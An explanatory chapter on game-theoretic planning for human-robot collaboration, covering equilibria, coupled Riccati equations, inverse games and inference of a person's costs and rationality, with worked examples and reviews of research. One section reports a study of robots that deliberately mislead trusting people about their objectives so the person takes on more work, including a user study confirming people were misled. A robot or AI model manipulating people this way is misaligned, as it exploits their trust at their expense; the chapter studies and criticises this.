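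A small game with made-up numbers shows what can go wrong. A person and a robot share a heavy lamp, and at each step whoever has it either keeps it or passes it to the other. Costs are discounted by half for each step into the future ($\gamma = \tfrac12$).

| What happens | Person's cost | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the lamp and keeps it | 3 | 4 |
| Person has the lamp and passes it on | 4 | 0 |
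| Robot has the lamp and keeps it | 0 | 3 |
| Robot has the lamp and passes it back | 4 | 4 |

If the robot always keeps the lamp, the person should pass it on, which lowers the person's total cost from 6 to 4. But if the person always passes it on, the robot should pass it back, which lowers the robot's total cost from 6 to 5.33. If the robot always passes it back, the person should keep it, and if the person always keeps it, the robot should too. These best responses form a cycle, so no pair of stationary, deterministic policies is an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, the person passes the lamp on with probability 2/3 and the robot passes it back with probability 2/5.

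Value iteration cannot find those probabilities, because at each state it compares two costs and picks the lower one. Starting from zero, it cycles through the four pairs of deterministic policies forever, so the costs keep changing.

Zinkevich and colleagues suggest accepting such a cycle as a solution, called a *cyclic equilibrium*, in which the players work through a repeating sequence of policies. They prove that value iteration finds one in a class of games where it cannot find a stationary equilibrium, and report that it found a cyclic equilibrium in nearly all the games they drew at random. This is less helpful with a human partner, because the person would have to follow the same cycle as the robot and be at the same point in it, and they cannot work out that point from the lamp's position.

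Zero-sum games can also be difficult to solve with methods faster than value iteration. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) contradicts the published proof that one well-known fast method converges. It presents a corrected version that converges and, in the paper's tests, was several orders of magnitude faster than other convergent methods.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

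Some games with continuous states have exact solutions that are cheap to compute. Suppose a load has drifted a distance $x$ from a mark, and both players want it back. At each step, the person pushes with $h$ and the robot with $r$, which moves the load to

$$x' = x + h + r$$

The person's loss is then $2x'^2 + h^2$ and the robot's is $x'^2 + r^2$, so they have the same target, but the person puts twice as much weight on reaching it.

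With one step left, setting the derivative of each player's cost with respect to their own push to zero gives $h = -2x'$ and $r = -x'$. Substituting these into the equation for $x'$ gives $x' = x/4$, so the person pushes with $-x/2$ and the robot with $-x/4$. The person's cost is $0.375x^2$ and the robot's is $0.125x^2$, a total of $0.50x^2$. A central planner that minimised the total would have each push with $-\tfrac37x$, bringing the load to $x/7$ at a total cost of $0.43x^2$. Separate players push less because neither counts how much the other benefits when the load is nearer the mark.

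Both costs are multiples of $x^2$, which makes it easy to add more steps. Suppose that, from the next state on, the person's cost will be $p\,x'^2$ and the robot's $q\,x'^2$. The next position then matters to the person with weight $a = 2 + p$ and to the robot with weight $b = 1 + q$. The same algebra gives

$$h = -\frac{a}{1+a+b}\,x, \qquad r = -\frac{b}{1+a+b}\,x$$

and the costs one step earlier are again multiples of $x^2$:

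$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{a + a^2}{(1+a+b)^2}, \qquad q_{\text{new}} = \frac{b + b^2}{(1+a+b)^2}$$

These are the *coupled Riccati equations* for this game. A single decision-maker has one such equation. Here there are two, and each needs the other's result, because each player's future cost depends on how hard the other will push. Starting from $p = q = 0$, they give:

| Steps left | Person's force | Robot's force | Person's cost | Robot's cost |
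|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.500x$ | $-0.250x$ | $0.375x^2$ | $0.125x^2$ |
| 2 | $-0.528x$ | $-0.250x$ | $0.396x^2$ | $0.118x^2$ |
| 3 | $-0.531x$ | $-0.248x$ | $0.399x^2$ | $0.116x^2$ |
| Many | $-0.531x$ | $-0.247x$ | $0.400x^2$ | $0.116x^2$ |

In a larger game, $p$ and $q$ become matrices, and each step requires solving a set of linear equations. This is fast even with dozens of state variables. The method fails if those equations have no solution, which happens in the corridor example at certain weights. It also cannot handle hard limits, such as a maximum force, because the best force is then no longer proportional to the state.

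### Fixing a plan or fixing a rule

The forces in the table are a *feedback* solution, in which each player knows that the other will look at the load again before the next push. In an *open-loop* solution, both players fix all their forces at the start. With one step left, the two solutions are the same. With two steps left, the first forces are:

| | Person's first force | Robot's first force | Person's cost | Robot's cost |
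|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | $-0.528x$ | $-0.250x$ | $0.396x^2$ | $0.118x^2$ |
| Open-loop | $-0.526x$ | $-0.263x$ | $0.382x^2$ | $0.119x^2$ |

To see why the robot does less under feedback, suppose it pushes a little less at the first step and leaves the load an extra centimetre from the mark. If the person's second push is already fixed, that centimetre is still there at the end unless the robot removes it. If the person responds to where the load is, they push harder and remove half of it. The extra centimetre then adds only half as much to the robot's later cost, so the robot's best first push is smaller.

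The person reasons the same way about the robot, but the robot will remove only a quarter of any extra distance, so the person has less to gain by holding back. Because the robot does less, the person ends up pushing slightly harder. Feedback lowers the robot's cost by about 1% and raises the person's by about 4%.

Feedback solutions usually better describe a person who can see or feel the load. Open-loop solutions suit movements that end before either player could react. Designers often use open-loop solutions even when the players can react, because they are easier to compute and can include hard limits.

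### Nonlinear games

Cars turn, arms rotate and people avoid obstacles, so few real games are linear with quadratic costs. *Iterative linear-quadratic* methods solve a series of games that are:

1. Guess a trajectory for both players, for example from the previous solution.
2. Near that trajectory, replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and each player's cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve this simpler game with the coupled Riccati equations, which gives each player a feedback rule.
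4. Simulate the real dynamics with those rules, usually making only part of the suggested change, to get a new trajectory.
5. Repeat from the second step until the trajectory stops changing.

Each round is quick, but the trajectory may keep changing instead of settling. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, note that these methods can be sensitive to the starting guess. If the guess takes a table to the left of a pillar, small corrections will never move the path to the right, even if that is better for both carriers. The result may also be only a *local* equilibrium, in which neither player gains from a small change but one of them could gain from a large one. A designer can look for this problem by starting from several guesses and comparing the results.

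*Iterated best response* is a simpler method that holds the robot's plan fixed and finds the person's best plan, then does the reverse, and repeats. In the load game with one step left and the robot's force starting at 0, the person's force goes from $-0.667x$ to $-0.556x$ to $-0.519x$, approaching the equilibrium value of $-0.5x$. Each round removes two-thirds of the error. If the players respond more strongly to each other, the plans can move away from the equilibrium instead. Other methods, such as DGSQP, solve both players' optimality conditions at once.

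Rabbani and colleagues compared these last two approaches with their own on a simulated race between two cars on a quarter-circle track, from 1,200 starting positions. Their method is for a robot without access to its opponent's cost function. A neural network, trained on about 27,000 trajectories, predicts the opponent's best response to any plan, and the solver searches for the robot's optimal plan given that response. Each method's times below cover only the runs it solved, and the last column gives the share of those runs in which the cars came closer than the safe distance.

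| Method | Solved | Median time | 95th percentile of time | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGSQP | 62.0% | 0.70 s | 7.34 s | 0.8% |
| Iterated best response | 88.4% | 0.24 s | 0.84 s | 8.4% |
| Learned response | 70.0% | 0.84 s | 2.20 s | 7.1% |

The most reliable solver was also the most likely to return an unsafe plan, so a robot should check any plan for collisions before using it, whatever status the solver returns. None of the methods was fast enough to replan at every step. Each plan covered ten steps of 0.05 seconds, and even the fastest method had a median solve time of about five steps. Rabbani and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed and did not claim to beat the other solvers, which had access to the opponent's cost function.

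### Replanning as the task goes on

People rarely follow a computed trajectory exactly, so most robots replan. They measure the state, solve a game over the next few steps, carry out only the first action, and repeat. This method is *receding-horizon* control, also called model predictive control. Replanning lets the robot adjust to what the person did, and each game can include hard limits on forces and positions.

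The games inside this loop are usually open-loop. In the load game, solving them repeatedly does not produce the feedback solution, even though the robot looks at the state before each one and so follows a feedback rule. If both players solve a two-step open-loop game before every push, they always use the first forces of that game, $-0.526x$ and $-0.263x$. Planning further ahead gives $-0.528x$ and $-0.264x$, which still differ from the feedback forces of $-0.531x$ and $-0.247x$. The players replan at every step, but they make each plan as if nobody will replan later, so the robot pushes about 7% harder than it would if it expected the person to correct.

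In *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*, Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) reduce this gap by adding a penalty on the final state for each player to the small games and choosing the penalties and horizon together. In the load game, extra final-state penalties of $0.400x'^2$ for the person and $0.116x'^2$ for the robot make a one-step open-loop game exactly equivalent to the long feedback game, because they account for the costs of all later steps. In larger games, they search for the penalties and horizon that come closest to satisfying the coupled Riccati equations.

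In simulations of two games without hard limits, the error is how far a trajectory strays from the exact feedback solution. In the game with two state variables, the largest error was 0.140 with an older method, which tunes only the horizon, and 0.010 with the new one. With four state variables, the largest error fell from 0.051 to 0.027, and the error added up over the whole run fell by a factor of about seven. A designer can also calculate an upper bound on the error without simulating the game. The bound was 0.0155 in the smaller game, close to the actual error, but 0.371 in the larger one, almost 14 times the actual error.

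In games like these, a designer could use the exact feedback solution, which the researchers computed for comparison. The method is more useful when there are hard limits, but there is little evidence for that case. In one simulation of an oscillating system, it kept the position and speed within their limits while the unconstrained solution exceeded them, but the researchers did not measure how close the result was to a constrained feedback equilibrium. The search for penalties can also return values that make the system unstable, so the designer has to check stability afterwards. The method so far covers only linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and no people took part in the tests.

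### Searching for large changes of plan

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* avoids local equilibria by searching through whole manoeuvres. For each vehicle, the program first builds a graph of possible states, linked by movements that last one second. An outer search then extends joint paths through the vehicles' graphs, starting with the most promising. For each joint path, an inner search holds all but one vehicle's path fixed and looks for a path that better meets the remaining vehicle's objective. If it finds one, the joint path is not an equilibrium, and the program discards it along with every joint path that begins with it.

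Discarding the longer paths is safe because the inner search compares a path only with alternatives that take the same number of steps and end in the same state. If a vehicle could improve the first half of its path with such an alternative, it could switch to it and then continue as before, so the whole path could not be an equilibrium. But this restriction makes the test weaker than the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium, because a vehicle can also gain by ending in a different state.

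In one simulated overtaking problem, a local solver left the faster car behind the slower one, while the nested search found an equilibrium in which the faster car overtook. Solutions typically took less than five seconds with two vehicles. With three, some took a few seconds, but one on a racetrack took 526 seconds. Building the graph for another overtaking scenario took several hours, although the program can reuse the graph.

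In the same work, simulated vehicles collided in most cases when they followed trajectories from different equilibria. They still collided in almost every scenario when each vehicle replanned at every step and always chose the equilibrium that was best for itself. If a person and a robot expect different equilibria, replanning alone may therefore not prevent an accident.

### More than one leader or follower

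A game can mix the solution types, as when a supervisor directs a robot while a second person works beside it as an equal. *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (Khan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows any structure in which each player has at most one direct leader. Players who neither lead nor follow each other play a Nash game.

Their solver starts with the players who have no followers and writes down the conditions for each one's plan to be optimal. Differentiating these conditions gives the slope of a follower's response, which is how much its plan changes when the leader's plan changes slightly. The leader's own conditions include this slope. If the leader also has a leader, that player's conditions include the derivative of the slope, and each further level adds a higher derivative. The solver drops these higher-order terms, then improves all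 the plans together with a version of Newton's method. The approximation is exact when costs are quadratic and constraints are linear, and it should be good when followers' responses are nearly linear. With only one leader and one follower, the higher-order terms appear in the Newton steps but not in the optimality conditions, so dropping them affects the search but not the conditions a solution must satisfy.

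In a test with three wheeled robots, one of which was guarding another from a pursuer, the solver averaged 13.6 milliseconds over 93 runs, well within the robots' time step of 100 milliseconds. In a simulated motorway merge, the front car of a convoy sped up and stayed ahead when it was the leader in the game and the merging car was the follower, but it let the merging car in first when the two played a Nash game. A designer who assumes the wrong structure would therefore predict the wrong order. The solver handles only equality constraints, so in the merge, collision avoidance was a term in the objective function rather than a hard constraint.

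### Simpler models of the person

Dragan gives a formula for each of her group's three simpler models of the person. The formulas below use costs where she uses rewards. In them, $\mathbf{u}_H$ and $\mathbf{u}_R$ are the person's and the robot's sequences of actions, and $x^0$ is the current state.

**The perfect collaborator** minimises the same cost as the robot, so the robot plans for both:

$$(\mathbf{u}_H^*, \mathbf{u}_R^*) = \arg\min_{\mathbf{u}_H,\, \mathbf{u}_R} J_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_H, \mathbf{u}_R)$$

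This is an ordinary planning problem in which the robot plans the person's movements as well as its own. People will depart from the plan because they have a different cost function, don't know that the robot shares theirs, or plan imperfectly, so the robot replans at every step.

Replanning updates the state the robot plans from but doesn't correct its model of the person. In the load game with one step left, a robot that minimises the total cost pushes with $-0.43x$ and expects the person to do the same, which would bring the load to $0.14x$. A person who minimises only their own cost pushes with $-0.38x$, and the load ends up at $0.19x$. If there were another step, the robot would plan from the load's actual position but overestimate the person's push again. The designer can detect this kind of error because the person's push differs from the prediction in the same direction every time.

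**The short-sighted collaborator** shares the robot's cost but minimises only the part for the present step:

$$u_H^{t*}(u_R^t) = \arg\min_{u_H^t}\, c_R(x^t, u_H^t, u_R^t)$$

The robot plans its own actions over the whole task, using this prediction of what the person will do:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{u}_R} J_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R), \mathbf{u}_R\big)$$

Suppose a robot is handing over a mug that the person will put on a shelf. If it offers the handle, a comfortable grip costs 0 now and 4 at the shelf, while an awkward grip costs 1 at each point. If it turns the mug sideways, the only possible grip costs 2 now and 1 at the shelf. A robot that expects the person to plan perfectly offers the handle, at a predicted cost of 2, but a short-sighted person takes the comfortable grip and the cost is 4. A robot that models the person as short-sighted turns the mug sideways,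 for a cost of 3. If the person was planning ahead, this choice raises the cost from 2 to 3.

**The person who responds to the robot's plan** has a separate cost function and treats that plan as fixed:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\min_{\mathbf{u}_H} J_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_H, \mathbf{u}_R)$$

The robot again minimises $J_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R), \mathbf{u}_R)$. To improve its plan step by step, it needs to know how this cost changes with its actions, both directly and through the person's response:

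$$\frac{dJ_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial J_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \Big(\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\Big(\frac{\partial^2 J_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\Big)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 J_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\, \partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The expression on the right comes from differentiating the condition that the derivative of the person's objective with respect to their own actions is zero. It is valid only near a robot plan for which the person has a single best response that changes smoothly with the plan. If a slightly earlier merge would make the other driver speed up instead of braking, the response jumps, and the gradient at the current plan does not capture that jump.

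In the load game with one step left, the second derivatives of the person's cost are 6 and 4, so the person pushes 2/3 of a unit less for every unit that the robot adds. Including this slope changes the robot's force from $-0.25x$ to $-0.10x$. The robot can leave most of the work to the person, who cares more about the result and responds with $-0.60x$. The robot's cost falls from $0.125x^2$ to $0.100x^2$, while the person's rises from $0.375x^2$ to $0.540x^2$.

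The robot is therefore a Stackelberg leader if the designer includes the term for the person's response. Rabbani and colleagues leave this term out to get a Nash equilibrium. Their solver requires the person's plan to be a best response, but treats that plan as fixed when it improves the robot's plan.

The slope also depends on having the right cost function for the person. Suppose the person in the load game gives the load's position a weight of 1, not the 2 that the robot assumes. The robot still pushes with $-0.10x$ and expects the person to push with $-0.60x$, but the person pushes with only $-0.45x$. The load stops at $0.45x$ instead of $0.30x$, and the robot's cost is more than twice what it predicted.

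## Estimating the person's cost function, and allowing for error in the estimate

In the load game, a robot that assumed the wrong weight in the person's cost function incurred more than twice the cost it had predicted. A robot seldom knows that weight in advance. It can watch what the person does, or feel their force through a shared object, and infer a cost function that would explain their behavior. People make mistakes, so a single odd action shouldn't rule out a cost function.

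### Learning from one action

The usual model makes lower-cost actions exponentially more likely. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown part of the person's cost function, and let $Q_\theta(s,a)$ be the person's expected total cost if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and act in the best way afterwards. Then

$$P(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

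The number $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always take the cheapest action. If the robot starts with a probability $b(\theta)$ for each candidate, Bayes' rule gives the new probability after one action:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,P(a \mid s,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,P(a \mid s,\theta')}$$

The result becomes the starting point for the next action. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the same formula to whole car trajectories. There are infinitely many trajectories, so the paper computes the denominator by summing over a finite sample.

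Suppose the robot at the table initially assigns probability 0.5 to the person preferring the window and 0.5 to their preferring the wall. It uses $\beta=1$ and models the person as moving the table alone. Pulling towards the preferred spot has an expected cost of 2. Pulling once towards the other spot, and then towards the preferred one if the castors jam, has an expected cost of $1 + \tfrac12\cdot 3 + \tfrac12\cdot 2 = 3.5$. Someone who prefers the wall therefore pulls towards it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) = 0.82$, and someone who prefers the window does so with probability 0.18. If the person pulls towards the wall, the probability that they prefer it rises from 0.5 to 0.82. A second pull the same way raises it to 0.95.

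Doubling every cost and halving $\beta$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the designer can't estimate both the scale of the costs and $\beta$ from the person's behaviour, and has to fix one of them.

### What the person expects of the robot

This calculation is a small example of single-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function from the behaviour of one decision-maker. It ignores that the table moves only if both players pull the same way. A person who knows this will also consider what the robot will do. The table below gives the person's expected cost if they pull once in the direction shown and then follow the robot, which they expect never to change direction.

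| Person prefers | Person expects the robot to pull to | Cost of pulling to the window | Cost of pulling to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Window | 2 | 3 |
| Window | Wall | 6 | 5 |
| Wall | Window | 5 | 6 |
| Wall | Wall | 3 | 2 |

In every row, pulling the way the person expects the robot to pull costs them 1 less. Their choice therefore depends only on their expectation, and a pull towards the wall is no evidence of which spot they prefer. If all four rows are equally likely at first, the probability that the person prefers the wall stays at 0.5 after such a pull, while the probability that they expect the robot to pull there rises to 0.73. The single-agent calculation was wrong because it attributed the effect of this expectation to a preference.

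The pull does reveal a preference if the person thinks the robot can be persuaded. Suppose they expect it to pull to the wall once and then give way. For someone who prefers the window, holding out costs 3 and going along costs 3.5. For someone who prefers the wall, the costs are 6 and 3.5. If the person holds out, the robot can be 89% sure that they prefer the window. A robot learns less about people's preferences if they expect it to be stubborn, because they see no point in holding out.

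### Inverse games with missing and noisy observations

An inverse game works back from the behaviour of all the players to their cost functions, usually on the assumption that they are in equilibrium. Peters (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, treats it as a search for the most likely explanation of what the sensors recorded. Write $y$ for the recorded observations, $\mathbf{x}$ for the true states and $\mathbf{u}$ for the players' true actions. The problem is then

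$$\max_{\theta,\,\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{u}} \; p(y \mid \mathbf{x},\mathbf{u}) \quad \text{such that } (\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u}) \text{ is a Nash equilibrium of the game with costs } \theta$$

The states and actions must also obey the dynamics. The solver estimates the costs, states and actions together, which helps when a camera records positions but not speeds or forces, or misses part of the interaction.

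Peters compares this with two older approaches. One is to repeatedly guess the cost parameters, solve the whole game and check the result against the data, which becomes very slow with more than a few unknowns. The other is to choose the cost parameters under which the recorded behaviour comes closest to satisfying the conditions for an equilibrium. This is fast, but it requires every state and action, so any missing ones have to be estimated separately, without considering the game.

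The load game shows how the equilibrium condition can correct an error in the estimate. With one step left and the load at 1, each player's Nash force is minus their weight times the load's final position. If the person's weight is 2 and the robot's is 1, the load stops at 0.25 and the forces are −0.5 and −0.25. Suppose an observer knows the robot's weight and force, but a camera gives the final position as 0.30. The load then seems to have moved by −0.70, which implies a force of −0.45 for the person and a weight of $0.45/0.30 = 1.5$. But at equilibrium, a robot with a weight of 1 pushes with −0.25 only if the load stops at 0.25. Using that position instead of the camera's gives a force of −0.5 for the person and the correct weight of 2.

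The same condition makes the estimate worse if the players are not in that equilibrium. If the robot leads, it pushes with −0.10 and the load stops at 0.30. An observer who assumed Nash play would infer a load position of 0.10 and a cost weight of 8 for the person. The only sign of the error would be the large gap between the inferred position and the camera's reading.

In simulated traffic, including a motorway with five cars, Peters's method recovered objectives close to the true ones from noisy data. It was more robust to noise and missing observations than the method that minimises the discrepancy. A later version can handle limits such as a minimum distance between players, and it updates its estimates while the robot is moving. Peters demonstrated it on a mobile robot among pedestrians. Both versions assume open-loop play and estimate only the parameters of each cost function, so the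 designer must supply its form. They also use conditions that a merely local equilibrium can satisfy. The simulations are good evidence that the method can recover costs from poor data when the players follow the model.

### Which equilibrium the person is playing

Even a robot that knows both cost functions may not know which of several equilibria the person has in mind. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) study this problem in a shared workspace, where a person and a robot must each pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Each player's cost is the time they take, or infinity if the arms collide. There is often one equilibrium in which the person reaches first and another in which the robot does.

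Their robot gives each equilibrium a probability proportional to the product of two terms. One represents a social norm, which favours whoever can finish soonest. The other represents the person's personality, here meaning whether they tend towards equilibria that favour themselves or the robot. The robot estimates this personality by comparing the person's path so far with the path in each equilibrium computed at the start. It then applies the estimate to the new equilibria it finds as the arms move.

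Suppose that if the person reaches first, the person takes 3 seconds and the robot 5, and if the robot reaches first, the robot takes 2 seconds and the person 6. The norm favours the robot going first, because the robot would take 2 seconds going first and the person would take 3. If each extra second makes an equilibrium $e$ times less likely, the norm gives the robot-first equilibrium a probability of 0.73. But if the person's movements so far suggest with probability 0.9 that they put themselves first, combining this with the norm gives the person-first equilibrium a probability of 0.77, so the robot should wait.

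Bansal and colleagues report that, in 30 trials with simulated people, this method had less than half as many collisions as the best baseline and finished sooner. A purely defensive robot was even safer but took the longest. The simulated people were defensive, selfish or norm-following, all behaviours that the method could represent.

A pilot study with six people gave a different result. Each person used a gamepad to control one simulated arm and did six trials with each of three robots, which were defensive, selfish and inferring. The defensive robot took 36.2% longer than the selfish one to complete the whole task. The inferring robot matched the selfish one's times but had the most safety stops, although the hypothesis was that it would have fewer than the selfish robot. With practice, people had fewer stops with the two fixed robots, but not with the inferring one. Bansal and colleagues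 suggest that people could learn to work around a robot that always behaved the same way, and that the robot's faster reactions may also have contributed. The sample was too small for significance tests, but the result points to a real difficulty that arises when the robot and the person are each trying to work out which equilibrium the other is playing.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, train a robot for partners who adapt in this way. They start with a set of fixed robot policies, called level 0. They then train simulated people, at level 1, to work with any of these policies, which requires finding out which one they are paired with. Finally, they train the robot, at level 2, to work with these simulated people. Each level trains with frozen policies from the level below, so the two sides can't develop a private convention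 that would fail with anyone else.

Biswas and colleagues tested the robot in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* that two players can complete only by working together. With eight simulated adaptive partners it had not played with before, the robot succeeded in 90% of episodes, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method. When each pair played for longer, the success rates they list for the eight partners averaged 98%, although they give the average as 93.5% in the text.

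The level-1 partners learned to wait until the other player showed which recipe it was making. The level-2 robot learned to expect this and commit to a recipe first. Other methods kept switching between recipes. The robot therefore solved the equilibrium problem by choosing an equilibrium and letting the partner follow. This works well when both players want the same thing and the partner is likely to wait. At a doorway, the robot would collide with a person who also commits first. Biswas and colleagues leave user studies and games with differing objectives to future work.

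### When the person does not know the robot's cost

The person has to guess the robot's aims too, and a robot that knows this may gain by misleading them. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study a game in which the robot knows both objectives but the person knows only their own. The person updates a belief about the robot's objective from its actions. Losey and Sadigh compare four assumptions that the robot could make:

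- a *conservative* robot acts as if the person already knew its objective;
- an *optimistic* robot acts as if it could make the person believe anything;
- a *Bayesian* robot expects the person to realise that its actions may be meant to influence them;
- a robot with a *trusting* model expects the person to interpret its actions as those of a conservative robot.

In their example, a person and a robot bring plates to a table. There are two trips, and only one player can carry plates on each, up to two at a time. Each player's reward is the final number of plates, minus a personal constant times the square of the number they carried on each trip. The robot's constant is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25.

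A conservative robot brings two plates on both trips. Its reward is $4 - 0.2(4+4) = 2.4$, and the person's is 4. Suppose instead that the robot brings only one plate on the first trip. A conservative robot would do so only if its cost constant $\theta_R$ were at least 1/3, because carrying two plates gives $2-4\theta_R$ and carrying one gives $1-\theta_R$. A trusting person concludes that the robot finds plates hard to carry, so the person brings two on the second trip. The robot's reward rises to $3-0.2 = 2.8$, and the person's falls to $3-0.25\cdot 4 = 2$.

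A more suspicious person would work out that the trick benefits the robot whenever $3-\theta_R$ exceeds $4-8\theta_R$, which is true for any constant above 1/7. But even a suspicious person who initially considers every constant from 0 to 1.5 equally likely will have an average estimate of 4/7 after seeing a single plate, and will still carry the remaining plates. If they start out fairly sure that the constant is low, their estimate is only 0.22, and the robot does better to carry all four plates itself. A trusting person with the same initial belief arrives at 0.43 and carries the remaining plates. People are therefore safest when they both know roughly what the robot's constant is and realise that the robot might be trying to influence them.

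Misplaced trust doesn't always harm the person. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table to a goal, where the person initially underestimated how heavily the robot's cost function penalized effort. A robot with the trusting model began by pulling the table away from the goal, which convinced the person to take over. This lowered both players' costs compared with the conservative robot. But if the person did not learn as the robot's model predicted, the robot could do worse than the simpler robots, because pulling the table away had achieved nothing.

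Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with a virtual robot, which also had an incentive to keep them involved. In five trials the robot helped throughout, and in another five it started by pushing the pendulum off balance. The second strategy made people control the pendulum for more of the time ($p<0.001$), but the pendulum stayed upright for less time ($p<0.05$). On a seven-point scale, people's agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the first strategy and 3.45 for the second, although that was still one of its aims. They felt they understood the robot about equally well in both cases.

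The survey supports the claim that the robot misled people. The extra effort is weaker evidence, because a pendulum needs more correction after the robot unbalances it, whatever the person believes. The robot also followed a simple hand-written rule based on the trusting model instead of solving the game.

Losey and Sadigh suggest that such robots could keep rehabilitation patients involved. They recommend that a robot that is unsure how much people trust it should assume that people learn quickly, because it will then make fewer misleading moves. This assumption protects the robot's performance more than it protects the person. A designer who wants to protect the person can use the conservative model, which gives up any gain from the person's ignorance, or tell the person the robot's objective. Giving the robot the person's cost function would also help, because the trick with the plates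 lowers the total reward from 6.4 to 4.8.

### How rational the person is, and who is leading

An error in $\beta$ can reverse what the robot learns about the cost function. In the load game with the load at 1, suppose the robot pushes with −0.10 and the person's weight is equally likely to be 2 or 1. The exponential model then gives a normal distribution of pushes around the person's best response, which is −0.60 for a weight of 2 and −0.45 for a weight of 1. If the person pushes with exactly −0.45, the probability that their weight is 1 rises to 0.76 when $\beta=20$ but falls to 0.47 when $\beta=1$. This happens because the cost function rises more steeply around the best response when the weight is larger, which makes the distribution of pushes narrower and its peak higher. When $\beta=1$, both distributions are so wide that the one for a weight of 2 is higher even at −0.45.

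The robot can estimate $\beta$ from the same data. Suppose it knows that the weight is 2 and starts with equal probabilities for $\beta=20$ and $\beta=1$. A push of −0.60 raises the probability of the higher value to 0.82. A push of −0.20 instead lowers it to less than 0.001. The robot should then expect the person's next push to vary more than four times as much as it would if $\beta$ were 20.

Uncertainty about roles is harder to remove. Suppose a person with a weight of 2 leads, anticipating that the robot will make up part of any shortfall. They push with a force of −1/3, the robot responds with −1/3, and the load stops at 1/3. A person with a weight of 1 who takes the robot's force as given would also push with −1/3. From this step alone, the robot can't distinguish a leader from a follower who cares half as much about the position.

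Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the cost function beforehand from recorded human driving. Their robot car then estimates only the other driver's role and rationality, with two possible roles and three possible values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20). The car uses these estimates in a *safety monitor*, which takes control from the planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. The standard monitor is based on a zero-sum game and guards against anything the other driver could physically do. Tian and colleagues' monitor ignores trajectories whose probability is below 0.001. If the driver stops behaving as the game predicts, the estimate of $\beta$ falls, every trajectory becomes plausible, and the monitor guards against the worst case again.

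They simulated 20 interactions for each kind of driver. In the roundabout, the rates at which the two monitors took control were:

| Simulated driver | Standard monitor | Adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the game | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows it with some noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Drives on regardless | 42.1 | 41.7 |

There were no collisions in these runs. When Tian and colleagues removed $\beta$ from the estimate, so that the robot always relied on the game, the robot collided with the driver who drove on regardless in 25% of interactions. When they kept $\beta$ but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores the robot, there were no collisions, but the monitor took control about as often as the standard one. The robot therefore needed the game to avoid unnecessary interventions and the estimate of $\beta$ to stay safe when the game was wrong. But 20 interactions without a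 collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real cars. The adaptive monitor flagged fewer of them than the standard one, but it still flagged situations that human drivers had accepted. The recordings can't show how those drivers would have reacted to a robot.

A robot can also plan for several possible cost functions at once. Peters calls this a *contingency game*. The robot follows a common plan until the time it expects to know which cost function is the person's, and has a separate continuation ready for each. Waiting one step at the doorway to see whether a stranger goes is a simple plan of this kind. In Peters's driving simulations, robots that planned this way were as safe as more conservative ones that expected never to learn the person's cost function, and they lost less time.

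### Estimating how far ahead the person reasons

When a model describes a person's rationality with a single number, all departures from the best action count as noise. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) instead models people as differing in how many steps they reason about the robot. The simplest simulated person ignores the robot. The program computes the robot's best response to that person, then a person's best response to that robot, and so on, up to five human policies.

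In the load game, these policies come from successive rounds of iterated best response, which soon settle near the equilibrium. The later policies are therefore hard to tell apart, but a robot loses little by confusing them because its best responses to them are nearly the same.

During the task, the program predicts how the state would change under each human policy and compares the predictions with what happened. It adds up the errors $R_j$ for each policy $j$ and gives that policy a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta R_j}$. The robot then minimises its expected cost over the five policies. If future costs are estimated with a quadratic function, the robot needs only the average of the five predicted human actions, so it can compute its response from a formula.

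Ascencio Trejo and colleagues simulated a person who switched at random between the five policies with fixed probabilities. In three cases, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, fell from 0.43–0.47 at the start to 0.002–0.042 after eight seconds. These figures should be read with some caution because the probabilities printed for each distribution add up to only 0.90–0.94.

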